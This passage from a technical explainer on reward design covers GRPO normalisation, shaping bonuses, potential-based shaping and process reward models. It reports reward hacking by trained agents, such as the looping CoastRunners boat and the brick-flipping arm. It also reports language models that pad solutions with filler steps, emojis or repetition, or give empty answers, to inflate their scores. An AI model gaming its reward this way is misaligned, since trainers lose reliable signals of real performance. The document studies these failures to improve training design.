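Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the proxy reward and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward, both measured after half a pass through the prompts. The correlation with the true reward seems fragile, because it was only 0.26 to 0.41 in variations of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, and each correlation was calculated from a handful of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy correlated better, at 0.29 to 0.94.

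Another experiment used four publicly available reward models to train six language models. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance and the largest increase in proxy reward every time, but it was also the least accurate on the language models' own answers. It never produced the largest increase in true reward, and in four of the six cases it produced the smallest. When it trained Pythia-2.8B, the proxy reward rose by 0.583 and the true reward by 0.094. The most successful reward model for Pythia-2.8B raised the proxy reward by only 0.288, but the true reward by 0.167.

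High variance thus makes the proxy reward rise faster, and the proxy's accuracy largely determines how much that rise improves performance on the true objective. The most successful reward model also differed between language models. A reward for only one particular answer is steep for a model that sometimes gives that answer and flat for a model that almost never does.

Variance matters because training follows a gradient. Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 work as well as 1 and 0.

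Multiplying the rewards by a large constant increases their variance, but it also enlarges the noise in gradient estimates. When the gradient is small, an estimate from a few sampled answers can be mostly noise. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying the rewards did not change the results.

### How normalisation amplifies a small bonus

One popular training method rescales rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates the advantage of answer i as

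A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division by σ, not the subtraction of μ, as the step that changes the objective. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between a gentle reward and a steep one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between their rewards. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same advantages, +1 and −1, as scores of 1 and 0. This helps if the small difference is meaningful, but it also enlarges differences that the designer intended to be small.

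Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns a bonus of 0.01. The model gives four wrong answers to a hard problem, two of them in the right format. The rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, and the normalised advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which gives about ±0.87.) The whole update for this problem therefore reinforces format, with the same advantages as if there were no bonus and two of the four answers had been correct.

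Without the bonus, all four rewards would be 0, and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards gives no useful advantage. With a bonus of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the advantages would still be +1 and −1. The size of the bonus hardly matters unless it is about as small as the constant that implementations usually add to σ to avoid dividing by zero.

The effect almost disappears when one answer in the group is right. If one of the two well-formatted answers is correct, the rewards are 1.01, 0.01, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, while the other three have advantages between −0.56 and −0.59, so format makes little difference among the wrong answers. A tiny bonus determines the advantages only when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, which is common when problems are much too hard or too easy for the model.

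Dividing each group by a different number can also change the target. Suppose that 60% of problems are too hard for the model and 40% are easy, and that a rigid answer template earns the 0.01 bonus but makes the model fail the easy problems. Half of the answers in each group use the template. By the reward as written, the template is a bad idea, because its average effect is

0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.99 = −0.39

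After normalisation, answers with the template have an advantage 2 points higher than the others on hard problems and 2 points lower on easy ones, so the average effect is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4

If using the template is a general habit that the model cannot easily limit to hard problems, training will tend to strengthen it. The Optimization Verification test would correctly identify the learning algorithm as the cause, because answering without the template still earns a higher proxy reward.

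Some experimental evidence suggests that normalisation affects where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, under which training settles on a stable mixture of two answers. In its calculations, dividing by σ moved the final mixture by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predictions. In its other tests, however, normalisation usually made only a modest difference.

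The danger depends on the kind of reward. When every answer scores either 0 or 1 and k out of N are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √( (k/N)(1 − k/N) )

In a group of eight answers with at least one correct and one wrong, σ is between 0.33 and 0.5. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dividing by σ therefore multiplies advantages by 2 to about 3. In the format example, the same division multiplies them by 200.

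Finely graded rewards can cause similar trouble. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, with a reward based on the share of people who had named each item. If 40 people responded, an item that one person named could receive the same normalised advantage as one that all 40 named. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. This was a worst case, since a different model with an added control on list length trained well and even benefited from the division used to normalise the advantage.

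Normalisation can also enlarge small differences that are only noise. If a learned reward model gives nearly equal scores to several equally good answers, dividing by σ turns its random errors into full-sized advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and diversity of answers when the reward was dense and noisy, but made little difference when it was sparse and noise-free.

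Designers can normalise without this side effect by dividing by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. Every group then has the same divisor, so a bonus of 0.01 remains a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. However, groups with real but small differences in quality again produce small updates.

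## Bonuses that change which behaviour is best

Even a tiny bonus per step can make the wrong behaviour the best one if the agent can earn it repeatedly.

### A loop in the corridor

Take the corridor without the door. Reaching the goal still gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, but the designer now adds a bonus b for every step to the right, including the last. Steps to the left cost nothing. An agent one step from the goal can finish at once and earn b + 1. It can also step back, step forward and repeat this for ever, in which case its rewards are 0, b, 0, b and so on. After discounting, these add up to

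γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²)

The loop beats finishing if this sum is larger than b + 1, which means

b > (1 − γ²) / (γ² + γ − 1)

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0205. If the bonus is 0.05, for example, finishing is worth 1.05 and the loop about 2.49, so the Optimization Verification test would blame the reward. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.27 and a bonus of 0.05 is harmless. (If γ is below about 0.62, no bonus of any size makes the loop worthwhile, and the formula doesn't apply.)

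When the agent is more patient (has a higher γ), a smaller bonus is enough to make looping better than finishing. Finishing gives its whole reward at once, so its value from one step away doesn't depend on γ. The loop spreads its rewards over all later steps, which count for more as γ rises. The whole loop is worth nearly 50 bonuses when γ is 0.99 but fewer than 5 when γ is 0.9. For γ close to 1, the threshold bonus is roughly 2(1 − γ).

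Designers can't avoid the problem just by lowering γ, because that also shrinks the value of distant success. In a corridor where the goal is 100 steps away, a success reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return from the start when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.00003 when γ is 0.9. Long tasks therefore need a γ close to 1, which is also where small bonuses most easily change which behaviour is best.

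With no discounting and a time limit, any positive bonus changes the best behaviour. An agent that knows how much time is left does best by stepping back and forth to collect bonuses until the last moment, then finishing to earn the reward for success. Because the agent still finishes, an engineer who looked only at the success rate would not notice the problem.

The reward slope need not be steep for this to happen. At the threshold for γ = 0.99, the bonus creates a slope of only about 0.02. The total reward around a closed path is what matters. If an agent can return to its starting point with a positive net reward, and can repeat the loop indefinitely, it will prefer looping to finishing when its discount factor is close enough to 1. In the corridor, the designer can remove this gain by subtracting b for each step to the left. Potential-based shaping does this systematically by subtracting,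 when the agent retreats, the reward it added for the advance.

### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known loop of this kind comes from an early version of the bicycle task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) cites this work as a case in which the agent rode in a circle and collected reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell attributed the circles to the same cause as the corridor loop, a reward for progress towards the goal with no penalty for riding away.

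Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained towards a faraway goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle of diameter d, the rider gains d metres on one half of the lap and loses them on the other. The lap is πd metres long, so circling earns 1/π, or about 32%, as much reward per metre as riding straight to the goal. Circling can still earn more in total because it can continue after a straight ride would have ended.

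One remedy is to penalize riding away from the goal. Martin later used a reward that fell as the bicycle pointed further from the goal, so the half of each circle facing away earned less than the half facing the goal.

Mirchandani and colleagues trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds. Success is rare at first, so the agent also receives a bonus λ for completing simpler instructions that help with the main one, such as going to the red ball. To prevent the agent from leaving the ball and coming back for another bonus, they give each simpler instruction's bonus at most once per episode.

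They also take the bonuses back when the agent succeeds. If the agent earned a bonus at step t and completes the task at step N, they subtract

λ / γᴺ⁻ᵗ

from the final reward. The division by γᴺ⁻ᵗ makes up for the discounting between the two steps, so the bonus and the deduction cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99, a bonus at step 10 leads to a deduction of about 1.22λ at step 30. A successful episode thus has the return it would have had without shaping.

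Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so λ still has to be small. Suppose there are five useful instructions, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and success earns a reward of 1. A failed episode collects at most 5λ, while success on the last step is worth about 0.37 after discounting. If λ is below about 0.07, every success therefore scores higher than every failure. Mirchandani and colleagues found that their method needed less experience to learn a range of BabyAI tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier language-based shaping method.

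*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes another loop, this time in a boat race where nobody set out to add a bonus. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

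People who played the game roughly as intended scored lower than the agent, so the reward was at fault by the Optimization Verification test. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

Clark and Amodei proposed remedies but did not test them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, or people could evaluate some of its episodes. Clark and Amodei thought very little feedback might have been enough. They also suggested learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that it might not transfer well. For example, an agent that had seen only small penalties for leaving the road might assume that leaving the road is never serious.

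Rewarding each target only once, as Mirchandani and colleagues do with instructions, would also have broken this loop. But the agent could still have collected all the targets and ignored the finish, because finishing would still earn no points.

### Lingering near the goal

An agent doesn't have to move back and forth if the designer pays it simply for being close. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stand still, and each step it spends waiting in the last cell before the goal pays c. There is no longer a bonus for moving right. Waiting for ever is worth c/(1 − γ), while finishing is worth 1, so waiting is better if

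c > 1 − γ

This threshold is even lower than the one for the loop, because the agent collects c at every step instead of every second step.

| Discount factor γ | Bonus per step to the right above which looping wins | Reward per step near the goal above which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0205 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.001 |

To keep the policy from lingering near the goal, the designer can make the reward for finishing larger than c/(1 − γ), or let the episode continue after success and give a larger reward per step at the goal than anywhere near it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used the second method with a simulated robot arm in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, but it did not entirely prevent lingering.

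The arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At each step it earned 0.125 with its fingers around the brick, 0.25 with the brick in the air, and 1 with the bricks stacked. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues found that the agent sometimes held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward.

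An unskilled agent can do better by holding on to the brick, even though a finished stack gives four times the reward per step. Suppose there are 100 steps left, discounting is negligible, and releasing the brick means five steps without reward. If the attempt fails, the agent gets nothing more. Holding on yields 25, and an attempt that succeeds with probability p yields 95p on average, so the agent should hold on unless p is at least about 0.26. A skilled policy would still score higher by stacking, so the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly here, but an agent that never lets go can't acquire the skill.

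The best reward that Popov and colleagues tried also gave more reward for carrying the brick closer to the stacking site, up to 0.5 per step. In the same calculation, this raises the probability at which stacking becomes worthwhile to 0.53. The extra reward makes lingering at the site more attractive, but it also leads the agent to bring the brick to where it can practise stacking. In the experiments, this benefit outweighed the drawback. When both bricks started on the table, the agent learned the full task only with this reward.

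The arm also earned the grasping reward without grasping. Popov and colleagues gave this reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that the arm would have to be holding it. But in one version, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this point was on the bottom face, so the agent flipped the brick over and left it upside down.

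The designers wanted the policy to lift the brick, but the grasping term gave the same reward for flipping it, which was much easier. If that version already gave a reward of 1 for a completed stack, stacking would still have been the best behaviour overall, so it is unclear whether flipping maximised the whole reward.

The obvious fix is to measure height from a point that flipping the brick doesn't raise. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the finished stack, in which the brick's top face is above its bottom face and its bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. They note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

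Popov and colleagues also trained agents without the bonuses. They started each episode at a random point along the path that an already trained controller takes to a completed stack. Some episodes therefore began close to success, so a reward for stacking alone was enough. All the agents trained this way learned a robust policy within a million steps. The method requires a controller or a person that can already do at least part of the task.

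### Paying language models for each step

Language models can have the same problem when they earn a reward for each step of a solution. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step, and the simplest way to use it is to add up the scores. A language model can't return to an earlier state, since each step makes the text longer, but it can write another step much like the last one. Because training usually doesn't discount later rewards, a filler step earns as much reward at the end of a solution as at the beginning.

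Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the MATH collection of competition problems. Each step earned up to 1 point, and a correct final answer earned 5. Six filler steps scoring 0.9 each would therefore earn 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

The model soon learned to raise its total score by writing more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained nothing about the problem. Later steps were single words or emojis. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the sum, which reached 146.42 for this response.

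The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model may explain why it gave such high scores. For each step in a set of sample solutions, they had another model complete the solution eight times from that point, and they labelled the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. An empty step after a good beginning is often labelled correct, because the other model can ignore it and still solve the problem. The label therefore measures whether the right answer can still be reached, even if the step contributed nothing.

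A fixed penalty per step deters filler only if it is larger than a filler step's score. With a penalty of 0.5, a filler step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total, but a penalty of 1 makes every useful step lower the total too. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding nonsense steps to correct solutions or repeating an existing step. With a fixed penalty, the padded solutions still scored higher than the originals. Dividing the reward by length also failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

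They proposed two other methods. The first, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.3 gets −0.6. No step's reward is positive, so padding with extra steps never increases the total.

The other method, Delta, subtracts from each step's score the score of the next one. For a solution with K steps, the rewards are

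r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃, …, rₖ₋₂ − rₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁, 0 (with k = K)

The last step gets no score of its own because the reward for the correct answer already covers it. Everything except r₁ cancels in the sum, so the total doesn't depend on whether the solution has 5 steps or 500. The rewards from any later step onwards add up to that step's own score, so the model still gets a separate signal about each step, regardless of how many steps follow.

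Gao and colleagues measured how many MATH test problems the model solved when it always chose the most probable next token:

| Reward used in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| With summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| With normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
| With normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
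| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The summed step scores made the model much worse than it had been before training. Normalising them only delayed the decline. Clip and Delta prevented it, but even together they improved on the reward for correct answers alone by less than one percentage point, or by about 1.2 points when the model sampled its answers at random.

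This problem can occur even when the reward model gives bad steps negative scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained such a reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. Training a model on the sum of its scores failed even faster, with both runs collapsing at training step 25. One run used step scores alone, and the other also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training.

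In one training example, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, which were fine, and then six solution steps, several of them wrong. The thinking steps scored 2.71 in total and the whole response 2.54, so the model would have scored higher if it had stopped before attempting the problem. The model learned to write general remarks about how to approach a problem without solving it, because such remarks carried almost no risk of the negative scores that a solution could receive.

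Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, so that the worst step determines the value of the whole response. If a solution contains a step that scores −0.5, twenty more steps at 0.9 would add 18 to the sum but leave the minimum unchanged. To fit this into ordinary training code, they multiply each step's score by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1 and favour low scores. As T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight, and the sum of the new rewards equals the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1. Steps after the worst one then receive almost no credit or blame, while the steps leading up to it share the blame.

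With the minimum, training on step scores alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average benchmark accuracy from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% from training on correct answers. It also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining step scores on all the problems with known answers on a tenth of them raised the average to 53.3%.

These scores are for the best saved version of each model, which favours any method whose performance peaks and then declines. The combination's advantage also came almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60%. The three methods had nearly the same average on the other four benchmarks. But the combination did best with two other base models too, beating training on correct answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it probably has some real benefit.

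Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to add steps, but it encourages the model to leave them out, because another step can only lower that score. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. In one run this happened at about training step 270. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Adding a reward for matching the known answer on a tenth of the problems prevented this, because an empty response never earns that reward.

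The baseline Cheng and colleagues used also affected what the model learned. When they subtracted the other responses' average score per step from each step's reward, responses with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to put its whole response into one step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token, over the maximum length of a response.

Known answers are not a complete safeguard either. In a run with another model, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the known answers. At training step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed four steps later. Detecting such responses and counting them as wrong did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

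### Paying for length

Some designers reward length itself, hoping that a model that writes more will also reason more. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead wanted a reward that would control length but still encourage long reasoning when a problem needed it. They had first trained two models with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and nothing for length. The models' reasoning grew anyway until it exceeded the available space of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell, at times almost to zero.

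The solution was a reward that depends on both correctness and length. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Shorter correct answers earn more, to discourage unnecessary reasoning, while longer wrong answers are penalized less, to encourage further reasoning on hard problems. The reward changes smoothly with length along part of a cosine curve, and a separate penalty applies for reaching the length limit. With this reward, length and accuracy were much more stable, and the model did better on the benchmarks.

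After enough training, however, the model began to repeat itself on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. Suppose a very short wrong answer scores −1 and a very long one scores almost 0. If the model has no real chance of solving the problem, it can gain nearly a whole point by padding its answer. A correct answer would still score higher, so repetition is the best strategy only on problems the model can't solve. Yeo and colleagues found that the pressure towards repetition was strongest when accuracy was low. The model also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it explored fewer alternatives.

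Adding a penalty for repeated sequences of words shortened the reasoning and improved benchmark results. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves rather than to the whole response. It also had a lower discount factor than the reward for correctness. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty counts for about 37% of its value 100 tokens earlier and for practically nothing 1,000 tokens earlier, so it mainly discourages the repetition and not the reasoning that came before it.

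The reward for a correct answer needed a higher discount factor, because useful ideas may come thousands of tokens before the answer. When Yeo and colleagues lowered this factor, the model switched between approaches more often, gave up on them too quickly, and performed worse.

Whether the reward favours longer or shorter answers matters a great deal. When Yeo and colleagues rewarded longer correct answers more than shorter ones, response length grew explosively. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made responses longer. They interpret this as a kind of risk aversion, since the model then has to be more confident before it is worth stopping to answer.

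A cap is a simpler way to limit the damage. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploited rewards for longer responses. Another reward in the same work increases with the number of complex reasoning actions in a solution, but only up to a preset maximum. The model can still get this reward by performing the actions without using them to solve the problem, so the maximum has to be small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

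## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

Potential-based shaping takes back on a retreat what it paid for the advance. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, each move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward does not change which policies are optimal, however steep or badly chosen the potential is. They also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

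### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. With discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, because γᴺ then shrinks towards zero (provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded). That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

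In the corridor, suppose the potential is −c times the distance to the goal. An agent one step from the goal has a potential of −c, so finishing earns c from shaping and 1 for success. If the agent instead steps back and forth forever, each step back earns c − 2γc and each step forward earns 2c − γc. With c = 100 and γ = 0.99, these rewards are −98 and 101, and their discounted sum over the endless loop is exactly 100. For any c, the loop earns c in total, which is 1 less than finishing earns. By contrast, a one-sided bonus of only 0.05 per step made the loop better than finishing.

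Ng and colleagues also reported a soccer-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues retell it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, because it received a reward for each new contact and no penalty for breaking contact. If the designer had instead assigned a potential of 1 when the robot touched the ball and 0 otherwise, making contact would have earned a reward of γ. Breaking contact on the next step would have brought a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to γ, so the two would have canceled and the robot would have gained nothing by vibrating.

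The γ in the shaping term has to be the learner's discount factor. If a designer leaves it out and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), this adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. The extra term rewards the learner for being in high-potential states, and it does not cancel.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues prove the second half of the theorem by constructing an environment in which a shaping term that is not potential-based changes the best action. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the same strategy to prove a more general theorem. A simple version of the proof compares two routes to the same end.

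Suppose an agent in state s can go straight to a final state e, or go there by way of another state u. The direct route earns F(s, e) from shaping, and the detour earns F(s, u) + γF(u, e). If the two amounts are equal for every possible s and u, then

F(s, u) = F(s, e) − γF(u, e)

This is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −F(s, e). If the amounts differ by Δ for even one pair of states, we can build an environment in which the agent's only choice is between these two routes, and set the task reward so that the route with less shaping is better by Δ/2. Shaping reverses the order, and the agent learns the worse route. A term that gives different rewards for two actions with the same result fails in much the same way.

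This half of the theorem applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the environment. Ng and colleagues note that other bonuses may be harmless under further assumptions about the task. In the corridor, for example, small one-sided bonuses did not change the best policy when γ was 0.9.

### The same gradient and the same traps

Because the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), the expected return with shaping is

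J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero. The exact policy gradient is therefore the same with and without shaping, for every setting of the policy's parameters. The designer can make the reward slope arbitrarily steep without changing the size of the gradient or the sharpness of any optimum.

Potential-based shaping also leaves local optima where they were. In the corridor with a door, walking to the goal was worth 0.39 and leaving by the door was worth 0.1. Let the potential be −0.1 times the distance to the goal, and zero once the agent has left by either end. The start is ten steps from the goal, so its potential is −1. Shaping therefore adds 1 to both returns, which become 1.39 and 1.1, and a policy that always leaves by the door is exactly as stuck as before.

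Potential-based shaping may not even help with the original problem of sparse rewards. Suppose no agent in a batch of episodes reaches the goal before the time limit, and the potential is zero when an episode ends. From any cell, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ of that cell, whatever the agent does next. A learner that evaluates actions by their complete returns therefore gets no information about whether to step left or right.

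### Where the help comes from

Most learners update their estimate of each state's value from a single reward plus the current estimate for the next state, rather than from complete returns. This is known as bootstrapping. If all the estimates start at zero, the first step towards the goal immediately looks good and the first step away looks bad. The agent then explores in the direction of higher potential before it has ever reached the goal.

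A learner with a short horizon benefits for a similar reason. If it counts only the next k rewards, the shaping part of the sum is γᵏΦ(s_k) − Φ(s₀), so the potential of the state it reaches stands in for all later rewards. The best stand-in is V*, the return an optimal policy would get from that state. With Φ = V*, an optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the learner can choose optimally by looking one step ahead. But a bad potential can lead the same learner to choose the wrong actions, because the theorem covers only the complete sum of rewards.

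Potentials can also reduce noise in policy-gradient methods. Shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s), which has the same effect as subtracting an estimate of the expected return to get an advantage. If Φ(s) is close to the expected return, the gradient estimates vary less from batch to batch.

Since V* is what the learner is trying to find, designers have to approximate it. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal. They set the potential to the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, based on how many flags the agent had collected. The agent learned faster as a result.

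The benefit can be much smaller in complex tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling. This fits the theorem, since multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change the best policy, as it can with an ordinary bonus.

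### A potential as a starting belief

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out exactly what shaping does to one common kind of learner. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a), called a Q-value, of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it changes that estimate by a small fraction (the learning rate) of the error

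r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. A second learner that receives no shaping but starts with every Q-value higher by Φ(s) has the same error. Its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′), and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The two learners therefore make the same first update, and by induction the same updates ever after, if they have the same experiences.

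They also behave the same way, because raising all the Q-values in a state by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them, and most methods of choosing actions use only those differences. Wiewiora extended the result to other bootstrapping methods and suggested that designers of small tasks set the starting Q-values instead of using shaping.

A steep but wrong potential therefore gives the learner a strong false belief. Suppose every episode starts in a lay-by, where the agent can wait for no reward or leave for good on a route worth 0.5. The designer wrongly gives the lay-by a potential of 5 and every other state 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is −5 for leaving and −0.05 for each step of waiting. The discounted total for waiting forever is also −5, so leaving is still better by 0.5, but the learner has to discover this. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that always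 takes the action with the higher Q-value wastes about 2,300 steps waiting, even if its Q-value for leaving is correct from the start. A potential of 50 raises this to about 4,600.

Starting values that are too low can be worse than values that are too high. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose starting values are too low may need exponentially many steps in the size of the task to find the goal. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep this number polynomial, because whatever the learner tries turns out worse than it estimated, so it moves on to something else.

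Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When the Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at −1 makes a bad action with a very small penalty look better than any untried action, so the agent repeats it. When the Q-values start at 1, even the best action at first yields less than its estimate. The agent learned quickly when the Q-values started at zero, although it took much longer to become reliable.

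Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. This preserves the differences in potential between those states and changes every reward except the last by the same amount. In the corridor with a door, when the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the goal, the agent receives 1.1 for leaving by the door and only 0.19 for the first step right. Adding 1 to the potential of every cell before the goal makes these rewards 0.1 and 0.09, so an agent early in training has much less incentive to take the door.

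But the last step to the goal now gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 1.1. If the potential were also ten times as steep, that step would give −8, and an untrained learner would learn to avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko derive from this that if success gives a reward of 1 and all other steps give 0, the potentials can span a range of at most 1. With a wider range, the first updates cannot both encourage reaching the goal and discourage every other ending. A steeper potential still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the learner may take a long time to find it.

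### Potential left over at the end

The guarantee fails if an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One pays 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a starting potential of zero, the shaped rewards are

100 + 10γ and 1,000γ

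The worthless ending scores higher for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on its actions.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because the leftover term then contains the potential of the second-to-last state instead.

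The rule can produce a large reward or penalty at the end of an episode. If the potential in the corridor is −c for each step of distance from the goal, an agent that runs out of time 15 steps away receives 15c on its final move. This offsets the earlier shaping rewards, so it doesn't affect the ranking of policies. But a bootstrapping learner that doesn't observe the time remaining may at first greatly overestimate the value of its last action.

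### Bonuses that depend on the past

Many bonuses can't be written as a potential over states. A common type, called intrinsic motivation, rewards an agent for novelty or for observations it failed to predict, so the same state earns a smaller bonus on later visits. One well-known failure is that an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may settle in front of a television that shows random noise.

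Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on anything, including the whole training history. The condition is that the expected value of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

must not depend on the action at step t, for every step t. Their simplest method pays the bonus as usual and takes all of it back at the last step, with the same correction for discounting that Mirchandani and colleagues applied after successes. The method works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions.

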